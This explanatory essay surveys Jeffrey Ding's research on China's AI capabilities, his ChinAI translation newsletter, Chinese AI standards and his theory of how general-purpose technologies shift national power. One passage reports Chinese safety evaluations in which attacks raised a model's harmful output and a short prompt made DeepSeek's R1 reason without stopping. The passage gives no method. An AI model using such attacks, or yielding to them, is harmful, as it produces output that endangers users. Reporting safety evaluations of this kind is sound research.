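# Jeffrey Ding's research on China's AI strategy and capabilities

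## The 2018 report and its index of AI capability

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies how China develops artificial intelligence and how new technologies shift economic power between states. He moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at age three, earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Iowa and went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, where he finished his doctorate in 2021. He now teaches at George Washington University.

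Ding began this research as a graduate student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including the risks of advanced AI, and it closed in 2024. Ding was lead researcher on China at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which works on the politics and policy of AI. GovAI started inside FHI and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

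### The 2017 plan and the talk of a race

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China's AI industry to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025, and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final buyers. These were 150 billion yuan (about $22.5 billion) in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Based on a market-research estimate of roughly 15 billion yuan for 2017, meeting the 2020 target would require tenfold growth in three years.

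The plan was partly a response to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that in March 2016 beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game invented in China. Two professors who advised on the plan described this as a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. By the end of 2017 Americans were using the same phrase about China. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, urged the US government to respond with its own AI strategy. National Security Council staff wrote in a memo on 5G phone networks about China winning the "algorithm battles". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), who followed Chinese policy for the translation project DigiChina, noted how much attention the media had given the 2030 goal. The plan also had less striking aims, such as building a regulatory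 regime for AI.

### Four myths

Ding responded with *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), based partly on his own translations of Chinese texts. He organised it around four beliefs he thought were wrong: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that a unified state directs the whole effort from the top, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that there is little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety in China.

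China's AI planning began before the State Council issued its 2017 AI plan. A 2016 State Council plan for emerging industries listed AI sixth among 69 tasks. The same year, four agencies issued a three-year AI plan under the "Internet Plus" policy. In February 2017 the government added AI to a list of 15 scientific megaprojects, a format that dates from a 2006 science plan. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the 2017 plan.

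Ding disputed that everyone involved in China's AI policy wanted the same thing, and he described a good deal of bureaucratic squabbling. The four agencies behind the 2016 plan all had a mandate to advance the industry, but the State Council then placed the office for carrying out its own plan under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a separate action plan that December. By the time the office opened, 15 bodies had a part in it. Companies also had their own money and aims. Alibaba alone had announced $15 billion of research spending. The state still had ways to influence companies, and Ding described party committees inside more than 35 technology firms and proposals for regulators to take 1% stakes that would bring seats on company boards.

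Ding's reply on ethics rests on thinner evidence. He pointed to a November 2017 book by researchers at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, and at a government think tank. The book has a chapter on the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference in California, and calls for "strong regulations". At a seminar to launch it, one law scholar wanted AI embraced without too much worry and another wanted its legal problems tackled early. This is enough to refute the claim of "little to no discussion", but so broad a claim is easy to refute. Ding's own counts suggest there was little engagement with the West. Only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution, as did three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, all three in Hong Kong.

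That leaves the arms race, and here Ding did something more ambitious than collect counterexamples. He tried to put a number on it.

### How the index works

The AI Potential Index estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability, from 0 to 100. Ding identified four drivers of AI development: hardware (the chips that train and run AI systems), data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver he looked for proxy measures, statistics that stand in for something nobody can measure directly, and expressed each as a percentage of the world total.

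| Driver | Proxy measures (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Financing of FPGA chip-makers, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | **Driver score** | **5.8** | **46.2** |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (**driver score**) | **20.0** | **5.5** |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
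| | **Driver score** | **16.8** | **37.3** |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | **Driver score** | **25.9** | **41.1** |
| **Index** | Average of the four driver scores | **17** | **33** |

(FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose annual meeting is one of the field's leading conferences.)

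Ding averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. China's driver scores add up to 68.5, for an average of 17, and the American scores add up to 130.1, for an average of 33. This led to the widely repeated finding that China had about half the AI capability of the United States. Ding described the index as a first cut and cautioned that its exact figures mattered less than their relative size.

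### How much the number can bear

Equal weighting is a choice, and Ding knew that people in the industry would dispute it. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the search company Baidu, held that data was the "primary means of production" in AI and that China's lead in it would outweigh its other deficits. The index makes it possible to ask how important data would have to be for that to come out true. If data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries draw level when

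20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

where 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of the other three scores. So 14.5w = 76.1, and w is about 5.25. Ding reported the answer as "over four times", which is true but looser than it needed to be. He had multiplied the data score by a factor x and divided the other scores by the same x, and found that x came to 2.29. Because both adjustments were bigger than two, he concluded that the relative weight was bigger than four. The relative weight is x squared, which is 5.25. His case against Qi Lu was stronger than he made it sound.

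The data score deserves hardly any weight. Ding had forecasts of China's share of the world's data but could not find a comparable American figure, so he used mobile phone users instead. The World Bank series he chose counts subscriptions, so it gives the United States 416.7 million "users", well above its population. India had more than a billion subscriptions in 2016, so it would far outrank the United States in data on this measure. It is also hard to see what a phone contract contributes to a self-driving car or a translation system.

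Without the data driver, China's average over the remaining three is about 16, barely different from before, while the American average rises from 33 to about 42. China then has under 40% of the American score. The well-known figure of half therefore depends on the proxy used for data, which affects the ratio mainly by lowering the American average.

The hardware score has a similar weakness. Half of it comes from the financing of FPGA makers, but Ding found only two such firms among each country's top ten chip companies. The index has no measure of graphics processors, which he described as the best option for training AI. Four of the top ten American chip-makers specialised in them and none of the Chinese ones did, so including them would probably have widened the gap between the two countries.

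China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, too large a jump to reflect a change in underlying capability alone. If the index used the 2016 figure instead of the 2017 one, China's commercial score would fall from 25.9 to 13.6 and its index from 17 to 14. Estimates of China's share of total investment also varied widely. The index uses a source that put it at 6.6%, but Ding also cited a report by the data firm IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute that put it at 33%, over a period he could not establish. Using the 33% figure would raise China's index to about 19. A survey from the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung cites a Tsinghua University estimate of 60% for 2013 to 2018.

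All of these swaps leave the United States well ahead. The index was enough to rebut the claim that China was already winning, but it could not show much more about the size of the gap than that it was large.

### Second thoughts in 2019

Ding came to judge the index more harshly than most of his critics did. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020) that colleagues at GovAI had debated whether to release it. Their interview, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, was recorded at a conference in London in October 2019. In a talk at the same conference, he showed the index on screen and told the audience that "this is not a good approximation". By then he also thought China's supposed data advantage was overstated. He believed people were confusing an authoritarian government's advantage in controlling its population with an economic advantage, and that better face recognition would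 not do much for the wider economy.

He had already tried again in June 2019, when he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had asked him to assess China's national AI capabilities. As he described the testimony in the Future of Life Institute's *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he analyzed those capabilities in several ways rather than giving them a single score. He compared scientific inputs and outputs, such as research spending and publications. He examined each layer of the industry, from the open-source software that programmers build on, through the algorithms, to finished products such as smart speakers. He also assessed fields such as computer vision and language processing individually.

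The results were uneven. American companies had developed 66% of the open-source software at the foundation of the industry, according to a white paper Ding cited in his London talk, and this helps them recruit because engineers get used to their tools. China was ahead in face recognition, with about 900 patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 filed in the United States, though Ding suspected that this partly reflected demand for surveillance. The United States had more than seven times as many military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned" systems between 2003 and 2015. Patent counts are also a crude measure, but readers can at least tell what is being counted. Overall, Ding concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States.

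Ding also told the Future of Life Institute that he had probably overemphasised central government policy in 2018, and that he would now look harder at local governments and at firms such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek. By October he was calling the general fault the "China abstraction problem", by which he meant writing that China wants something when the evidence concerns one ministry or one company. He said the index reflected a similar "tech abstraction problem", because it treated AI as a single thing that a country has more or less of. He was already making these finer distinctions in his newsletter and his research on technical standards.

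He disliked the phrase "arms race" for a related reason. Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships, and the Cold War powers could count missiles, but AI has no equivalent unit. He thought it mattered more which country could absorb the technology and spread it through its economy, an idea that became central to his later work.

### Who took it up

The index figure spread faster than the warnings about it. In April 2018 Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) treated a share of world inputs as a measure of quality. Its writer added that the United States led on every metric except data. That is true of the four drivers but not of the individual measures, because China was ahead on start-up funding. Ding's quoted comment was milder. He said some of the rhetoric about China was "overblown". His interviewer at the Future of Life Institute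 read the index as showing China about half as capable on all its dimensions, but the scores range from an eighth of the American figure in hardware to nearly four times the American figure in data. Wiblin and Harris repeated the "half" claim when introducing the episode in which Ding disowned it.

By then the Washington Post, Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review, among others, had cited his work. Specialists seem to have valued him at least as much for his reading of Chinese sources. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Allen (2019) thanked Ding and several others for translating Chinese documents on AI. An academic essay by de Seta drew on the 2018 report's account of how Beijing reacted to AlphaGo.

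The argument in Washington continued after the 2018 report. In 2020 Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published a paper asking whether China was beating the United States to AI supremacy, and stressed China's research spending, start-ups and internet companies. A year later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, suggested that China was poised to overtake the United States in producing new advances. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding objected that both had looked at who invents AI and neglected who puts it to use, a criticism that also applies to most of his own 2018 index.

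### The judgements on chips, data and research by 2026

Later indices are a weak check on Ding's. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) gave the United States 70.06 and China 40.17 for 2023, a ratio not far from Ding's. But on the same tool the United States only overtook China in 2018, so China was ahead in the years from which Ding took his data. Because the two indices combine different measures and disagreed about which country led in those years, their later agreement looks more like luck than confirmation. Another index, from the media company Tortoise, ranked China second in 2019, and the South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* reported that the index had China on course to pass the United States within five to ten years. The separate judgements in Ding's report are a fairer test of it than its index.

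Ding's assessment of chips has held up best. He wrote in 2018 that catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all", and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) still puts the United States ahead in deploying advanced computing power. However, American export controls have since deliberately held China back, so this is not a clean test of his assessment. He left supercomputers out of the index because their link to AI was speculative, but noted, more perceptively, that they might come to matter if researchers learned to exploit large amounts of interconnected computing in one place, which is roughly how companies now train their largest models.

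Ding was wrong about data in the 2018 index but right in 2019. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn largely from text that developers scrape from the internet, which has little to do with how many phones a country has.

The 2018 report's picture of Chinese research is now its most dated part. Ding thought that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the best algorithms from anywhere but lagged in fundamental innovation. They can clearly reproduce algorithms quickly. Futurism, quoting Stanford's AI Index for 2026, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the two countries' models have traded places at the top several times since. In March 2026 the American lead on the Arena, a public ranking of models, was 2.7%. Chinese research may still lag somewhat in originality. CIW's *China closes the AI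 model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that China has 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all later citations.

China has lost the lead in AI start-up funding that it held in 2017. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW, although Chinese state funds make the comparison rough. With one twenty-third of the private investment, China still had models within 3% of the best. Ding's index assumed that a country's shares of money, people and hardware together approximate its share of AI capability, but by 2026 they did not.

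## Translating Chinese sources: the ChinAI newsletter and work on standards

In early 2018, around the time he published the report, Ding started ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese that he still writes most weeks. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, he describes it as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, the people who know most are already sharing what they know in Chinese, through government documents, think-tank reports, the press and "self-media" (accounts run by individuals).

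In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) described a "language asymmetry" in which Chinese readers see a great deal of Western writing about AI but few Western readers see Chinese writing about it. Chinese technology outlets translated and analysed any big Western development within a day or two, whether it was a DeepMind breakthrough or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

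Ding builds a typical issue around one Chinese article or report. He explains where it comes from, gives his main takeaways with translated excerpts, links to a full translation and recommends a few other things to read. Readers often choose the article. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, he previewed ten recent pieces with a line on who publishes each, and asked subscribers to vote for the next week's translation. Paying subscribers get the same content as everyone else, but their votes carry extra weight. Ding compares this model to how the Guardian and Wikipedia ask for money, and he uses some of the subscription money to pay contributors. ChinAI has grown to more than 30,000 subscribers. The entry for *ChinAI Newsletter* on the directory site Reletter puts the number who pay in the hundreds.

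### What the translations turned up

Ding translated an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li found that the company's algorithms still profiled its users very imprecisely, because departments treated customer data as their private property. The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms could not access the WeChat team's data. Li also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms, although English headlines in ChinAI's first year reported that China's technology giants were spending more on AI than Silicon Valley. The essay is a good argument against the data score in Ding's own 2018 index, since Tencent had an enormous number of users but could not pool its data on them.

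In early 2025, many articles reported that Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military were adopting models from DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had just startled the American industry. In *China's Compute Year in Review*, a ChinAI issue from early 2026, Ding pointed out that few people had asked how they were doing it. They were using "all-in-one machines", computers that vendors sold with the model already installed. According to the technology outlet Leiphone, these machines were all over trade shows and airport advertisements, but four months later hardly anyone was buying them. Some ran only distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the full one, and the software was difficult to update without new hardware. Many buyers had mostly wanted the publicity, and many companies gave up because they lacked the skills to maintain the system. The Leiphone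 article gives good reason to doubt the early reports, but it covers only this product and doesn't show how widely the models were used, since a hospital without such a machine could still use DeepSeek over the internet.

Ding also corrects claims about chips. In the mid-2026 issue, he wrote that outlets had spread misinformation by reporting that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese lab, had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. He then described a real first, a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Meituan, a company better known for food delivery, had trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

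The most interesting 2026 issue for AI safety is Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has run a safety benchmark for Chinese models since April 2024. In July 2025 it published tests of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu write code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attacks designed to provoke such output. Peking University researchers found a prompt of a few words that made DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping.

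In 2025 Ding told readers that the benchmark had narrowed and was now largely about hallucinations. In this issue he said he had been wrong, having missed the coding tests. Ding reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, so if he overlooked published results, it is not surprising that English-language coverage misses a lot. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security". When CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, they called this a "content security risk", which is a different concern from a model writing dangerous code.

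### The 2018 white paper on standards

The same ministry oversees the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which led the drafting of a white paper on AI standards that the government published in January 2018. Ding translated parts of it for DigiChina, and *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) explained why it mattered.

About 30 organisations contributed. Most were companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the face-recognition firm SenseTime and the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Several universities also took part. Ding and his co-authors noticed the absence of civil society groups like those leading similar discussions in the United States.

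The drafters sorted AI standards into five layers, from basic terminology to applications, with safety and ethics applying to all of them. They listed 200 existing or proposed standards and marked 23 as urgent. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the drafters warn that AI can infer things about people that they never agreed to disclose, so consent alone is not enough protection. They also call for attention to the harm that government departments could do by misusing personal data. They admit that China was well behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips.

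Inside China, standards work a bit like regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even when they are not formally binding. Abroad, they can make money for patent holders. If a standard requires a patented technology, as those for 5G phones do, every company that builds to it owes the patent holder royalties. Chinese officials also wanted standards to give them what they call the "right to speak", because they had felt left out when others wrote the rules of the internet.

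SC 42, a new AI committee under the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. At the meeting, a CESI official became convener of one of the committee's study groups. A senior director at Huawei chaired the committee, while the Americans won the secretariat, which guides its work, after a contest that insiders described as heated.

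Ding and colleagues thought Chinese success could shift AI policy towards government-driven technical bodies and away from independent voices. Their evidence shows that China participated heavily, but not that it got what it wanted. Of the 20 listed standards then on their way to international adoption, 19 were in biometrics and one was in robotics. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, still treats the white paper as proof that China wants to set the norms. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) was calmer, arguing that American alarm about China rested on a misunderstanding of how standards bodies work, and that Washington would do more damage by pulling funding or banning Chinese participants than by trusting the system.

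### How industry associations raised Chinese safety standards

Written standards alone do not make technology safe, and Ding later studied what does. *Reputation Collectives* (Ding and Dennis Li, 2026) starts from the puzzle that China has a remarkable safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation, even though many analysts regard it as the most likely source of a major accident with a new technology. Ding told the research funder Schmidt Sciences that the US Federal Aviation Administration held up China as a model when it was trying to help India improve its aviation safety.

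Their explanation is that in some industries one firm's accident damages the reputation of all the others. A reactor accident in one country can turn voters against reactors everywhere, so foreign operators have a selfish reason to help even the weakest Chinese operator. International industry associations help them do this by subsidising the efforts of firms that lag behind and shielding members from public naming and shaming.

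In the usual theory of self-regulation, associations work as clubs that set strict standards and deny the benefits of membership to firms that fall short. Ding and Li compared this mechanism with an alternative across two success stories, nuclear power and civil aviation, and a contrasting case, the chemical industry. Ding acknowledged the worry that self-regulation is sometimes just public relations. Three industries are also a small sample for building a theory, and Chinese regulators had their own reasons to prevent a nuclear accident.

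The paper suggests that its findings bear on AI. CAICT's tests look a little like the same mechanism, since CAICT works with a Chinese AI industry alliance to get companies to take part and keeps most of the bad results anonymous. However, that alliance is domestic, and it is not clear that one AI company's failure would hurt its competitors the way a reactor accident would.

### Chinese language models in 2023

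For GovAI, Ding and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote what they described as the first detailed study of China's large AI models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 models released between 2020 and 2022, chosen mostly for their size and the computing power used to train them. Ding and Xiao recorded who built and paid for each model, what data and chips the developers used, how well it scored and whether its developers discussed ethics. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs, read Chinese social media and applied for access to the four models then open to the public.

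They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. They based this partly on parameter counts, which their own account of WuDao 2.0 shows can be a poor guide to capability. English-language reports had called WuDao 2.0 the largest language model ever, with ten times the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3. But it was a family of separate models, and no paper clearly described the giant one.

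The findings on hardware are firmer. Developers reported training only three of the 26 models without chips from the American company Nvidia. Some developers were clearly short of computing power. Huawei, for example, stopped training its 200-billion-parameter PanGu model after using roughly a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3.

The study also improved on the 2018 report's thin evidence about ethics. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, had remarked that papers from Chinese research organisations typically did not discuss bias or ethics. Ding and Xiao found some discussion of ethics or governance in the papers or announcements for 12 of the 26 models, and none for the other 14. Without a comparable count of Western papers, it is hard to say whether 12 is low.

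Two months later, Xiao and Ding sounded much more sceptical about Chinese models. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Helen Toner of Georgetown University, they put China "years, not months" behind (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). They based this on Chinese researchers who had told them the gap was at least two or three years. They expected it to last because Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted research from abroad, depended on American chips, had to censor their chatbots and faced demanding rules. They wanted to persuade Congress that it could regulate AI without handing the lead to China.

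"Not far behind" is hard to reconcile with "years, not months". The first publication drew on benchmark scores and model sizes, and the second on the opinions of insiders, but a reader of both would not have known how large Ding thought the gap was. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he agreed that Chinese models were closer to one year behind than to five or ten.

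### DeepSeek as a test

Others shared the pessimistic estimate for a while. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in 2024 that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, and Fortune (2024) agreed with him after attending Shanghai's big AI conference. Then DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about 20 months after the Foreign Affairs article, and within weeks R1 had briefly matched the best American model. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so the estimate of "years, not months" no longer holds.

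The authors allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", and they could not have included DeepSeek in a survey of existing models because it was founded after the article came out. But their reasoning had a weakness that did not depend on DeepSeek. They compared Chinese labs to a cyclist coasting in the slipstream of the leaders, who would slow down if the leaders did. This comparison implies that the Chinese labs were close behind, since a cyclist in a slipstream is usually right behind the one in front.

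They were more right about chips. The former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, put American firms' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70% and Chinese firms' at about 10%. That summer, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) still described an industry that had to build around the chip shortage. But the shortage held Chinese models back much less than the article implied.

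The advice to Congress has held up better than the forecast. If Chinese companies caught up despite censorship and detailed AI rules, then regulation is less of a handicap than its American opponents feared, and less of one than Toner, Xiao and Ding expected it to be for China.

### Limits of the method

Ding chooses which sources to scan and which ten articles to offer, and his readers choose from those. This selection can affect how readers see a document. His excerpts from the white paper on AI standardization cover safety, ethics, privacy and the case for having standards, which DigiChina's editor called some of the most interesting parts. A reader who saw only those excerpts might think the paper was mainly about ethics. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later published a translation, *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, that included the long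 appendices, which are mostly lists of standards and examples of what companies do with AI. Ding's links to full translations and his notes on each source help only readers who follow them up. He also works quickly, and told subscribers that he had got through only half of the 40-page CAICT report.

Censorship is harder to correct for. Chinese technology journalists can be blunt about business, and Leiphone's reports on 2025 also covered companies that faked their computing revenue to raise their share prices. But journalists have less freedom to criticise the Party's policies, and military work mostly stays secret. A newsletter that relies on published sources will therefore tend to cover firms better than the state.

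What people write about AI ethics can differ from what they do. Ding and Xiao warned against taking the ethics passages in Chinese papers at face value, and treated them only as signs of growing awareness. SenseTime contributed to the white paper, which warned about privacy and government misuse of data. But a year later, in his lessons from the newsletter's first year, Ding named SenseTime as one of the companies involved in the mass surveillance of Xinjiang.

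## How general-purpose technologies change national power

While building up the newsletter, Ding was also writing an Oxford doctorate on how new technologies make some countries more powerful than others. During that time, he and Allan Dafoe, then the director of GovAI, took up the narrower problem that governments often call technologies "strategic" but rarely explain what they mean.

### What makes a technology strategic

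In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Ding and Dafoe argued that an asset can be very important without being strategic. It also has to carry an externality, which is an effect on others that buyers and sellers do not take into account. And that externality has to be rivalrous, so that one country gains or loses from it relative to another. Firms and individual armed services will not handle such an asset well on their own, so it needs attention from the top of government. Ding and Dafoe put this as a formula:

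Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

"Nationalisation" here means how far the effect stays inside one country, not state ownership. Because the three factors multiply, a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Infantry platoons depend on machine guns, but the guns carry no strategic externality because most countries can easily make or buy them. Basic science papers have large benefits, but rivals can read them too. The formula is better for asking questions than for measuring, since it has no units and the paper's examples score each factor as one or zero.

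Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies when early leaders are hard to catch because production takes long experience or huge investment. China's makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the top producers despite government support. The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread far beyond whoever pays for them. Railways in nineteenth-century America helped workers move, factories grow and wholesalers distribute food, and no railway company could collect all of that value. The dependency logic applies when an enemy could cut off a supply that has few substitutes. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply. A British blockade stopped shipments to Germany in the First World War.

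A technology can fall under several logics at once, and these can support opposite policies. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Export controls would exploit China's dependence on these firms, but the lost sales could help European and Japanese competitors build a cumulative advantage.

The paper's main historical example is the American alarm about Japan in the 1980s. One official measure showed a $17 billion American trade deficit in high-tech industries, but it included scales and cash registers because they came under "Office and Computing Machines". Analysts who counted high-tech products instead of whole industries found a $3.5 billion surplus. Meanwhile, the armed forces overlooked their dependence on Avtex, a clothing company that was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets, until it announced in 1988 that it was closing.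 Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that such episodes illustrate their framework but don't prove that a government using it would do better.

"The Logic of Strategic Assets", which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, argues that debates about AI paid too much attention to dependency, especially on chips, and too little to AI's role as infrastructure for the wider economy. Ding's larger theory is about how the benefits of a general-purpose technology spread through a whole economy over decades.

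### Two theories of how countries get ahead

Ding argued against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes the leading economy by dominating a few new industries and earning monopoly profits while its rivals catch up. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes in *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summed up the theory by saying that great powers reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

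Ding set out his alternative in his thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and developed it into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book won the 2025 Lepgold Prize for the best book in international relations. In October 2025, the journal Asia Policy published a roundtable on it, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), with four reviews and a reply from Ding. Drezner, one of the reviewers, by then agreed that scholars had concentrated too much on leading sectors.

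Ding borrowed the idea of a general-purpose technology from economists. Such a technology can greatly benefit an economy, but only after a long delay, and the electric motor shows why. Factories used to run their machines from one central steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout, which also required better machine tools. According to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), the first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899. They supplied 55% by 1919, and the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s.

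The two theories therefore expect different things:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| **When the effects arrive** | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later, after other inventions and much reorganisation |
| **How a country gets ahead** | It dominates innovation and earns monopoly profits | It adopts the technology more widely than its rivals, wherever it was invented |
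| **Where growth appears** | Mainly in a few new industries | Across many industries, old and new |
| **Which institutions matter** | Research and training for the best experts | Skill infrastructure |

Economic historians disagree about whether electrification raised productivity generally. Ding and Dafoe mention a study of manufacturing in five countries that questioned whether it did, but they prefer later research that tracked electrical patents instead of electricity use and found a general boost. The dispute matters for Ding because his theory depends on wide adoption eventually making a large difference to growth.

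### Why the argument depends on engineers

The claim that countries grow by using good technologies widely is close to a truism. Many countries could buy dynamos or computers, so Ding has to explain why some benefited much more from them than others.

Ding argues that a country's ability to spread a general-purpose technology through its economy depends on its skill infrastructure. Every industry has to adapt the technology to its own needs, which takes many competent engineers. Skill infrastructure includes the professional bodies and degree courses that turn what engineers learn in one industry into standard methods and teach them to people less talented than the pioneers. Electrical engineering and computer science became disciplines in this way, after the technologies had appeared. A country could therefore have the world's best inventors and still fall behind because it had too few ordinary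 engineers.

The theory's focus on how countries train engineers also makes it easier to test, because historians can study that training separately from economic growth. If Ding instead assumed that the fastest-growing country had the best diffusion, his argument would be circular.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding compared the theories in two periods when economic leadership changed hands and one when many people expected it to but it did not.

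Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution mainly to cotton textiles and their profits. Ding emphasised the spread of iron machinery across many industries, and argued that the main surge in growth came later than the cotton explanation implies. Britain also had a wide pool of skilled mechanics. Mechanics' institutes held lectures at night, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was trying to explain only how technology helped Britain rise, if it played the driving role.

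This case does not clearly distinguish between the theories. In his thesis, Ding considers iron and steam as both possible leading sectors and possible general-purpose technologies. Britain was ahead in both, so his conclusion depends heavily on how he interprets the timing and spread of growth.

The second industrial revolution is a better test because Germany and the United States led in different things. The United States became the productivity leader, although leading-sector theory would favour Germany, which had the star scientists and the most celebrated chemical industry. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable manufacture, the practice of making parts so uniform that any one fits any product of the same design. A broader supply of mechanical engineers helped these methods spread through much of American industry. Even in chemistry, the United States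 was better at applying basic processes across many industries. Electricity cannot explain much of the American lead, because its main effect on American productivity came after the United States had overtaken Britain.

Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century is the strongest counterexample to leading-sector theory. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economy. In his thesis, Ding found that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990. But in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up in productivity and income per head, while the United States moved further ahead in its use of computers. Computers had not changed Japan's service industries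 enough to raise productivity across the economy. Ding connects this to America's larger supply of people trained in computer science.

Japan's stagnation is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for Ding's alternative. Japan's property and stock market bubble burst just before the 1990s slowdown, and Ding and Dafoe had written that the country's macroeconomic troubles hurt its machine tool industry. A long slump may also lead a country to buy fewer computers.

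Three cases are very few for a general theory, so the book adds a statistical chapter that was not in the thesis. It tests whether stronger skill infrastructure in software engineering goes with wider computerisation in a group of countries beyond the great powers. Wei and Solingen describe the chapter as a test of how far the theory generalises, and Drezner counts the quantitative evidence in the book's favour. Even a clear result would support only the link between engineers and adoption, not the claim that adoption decides which great power leads. Causation could also run the other way, since countries that use more computers have more reason to train software engineers.

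### Electricity and the armed forces

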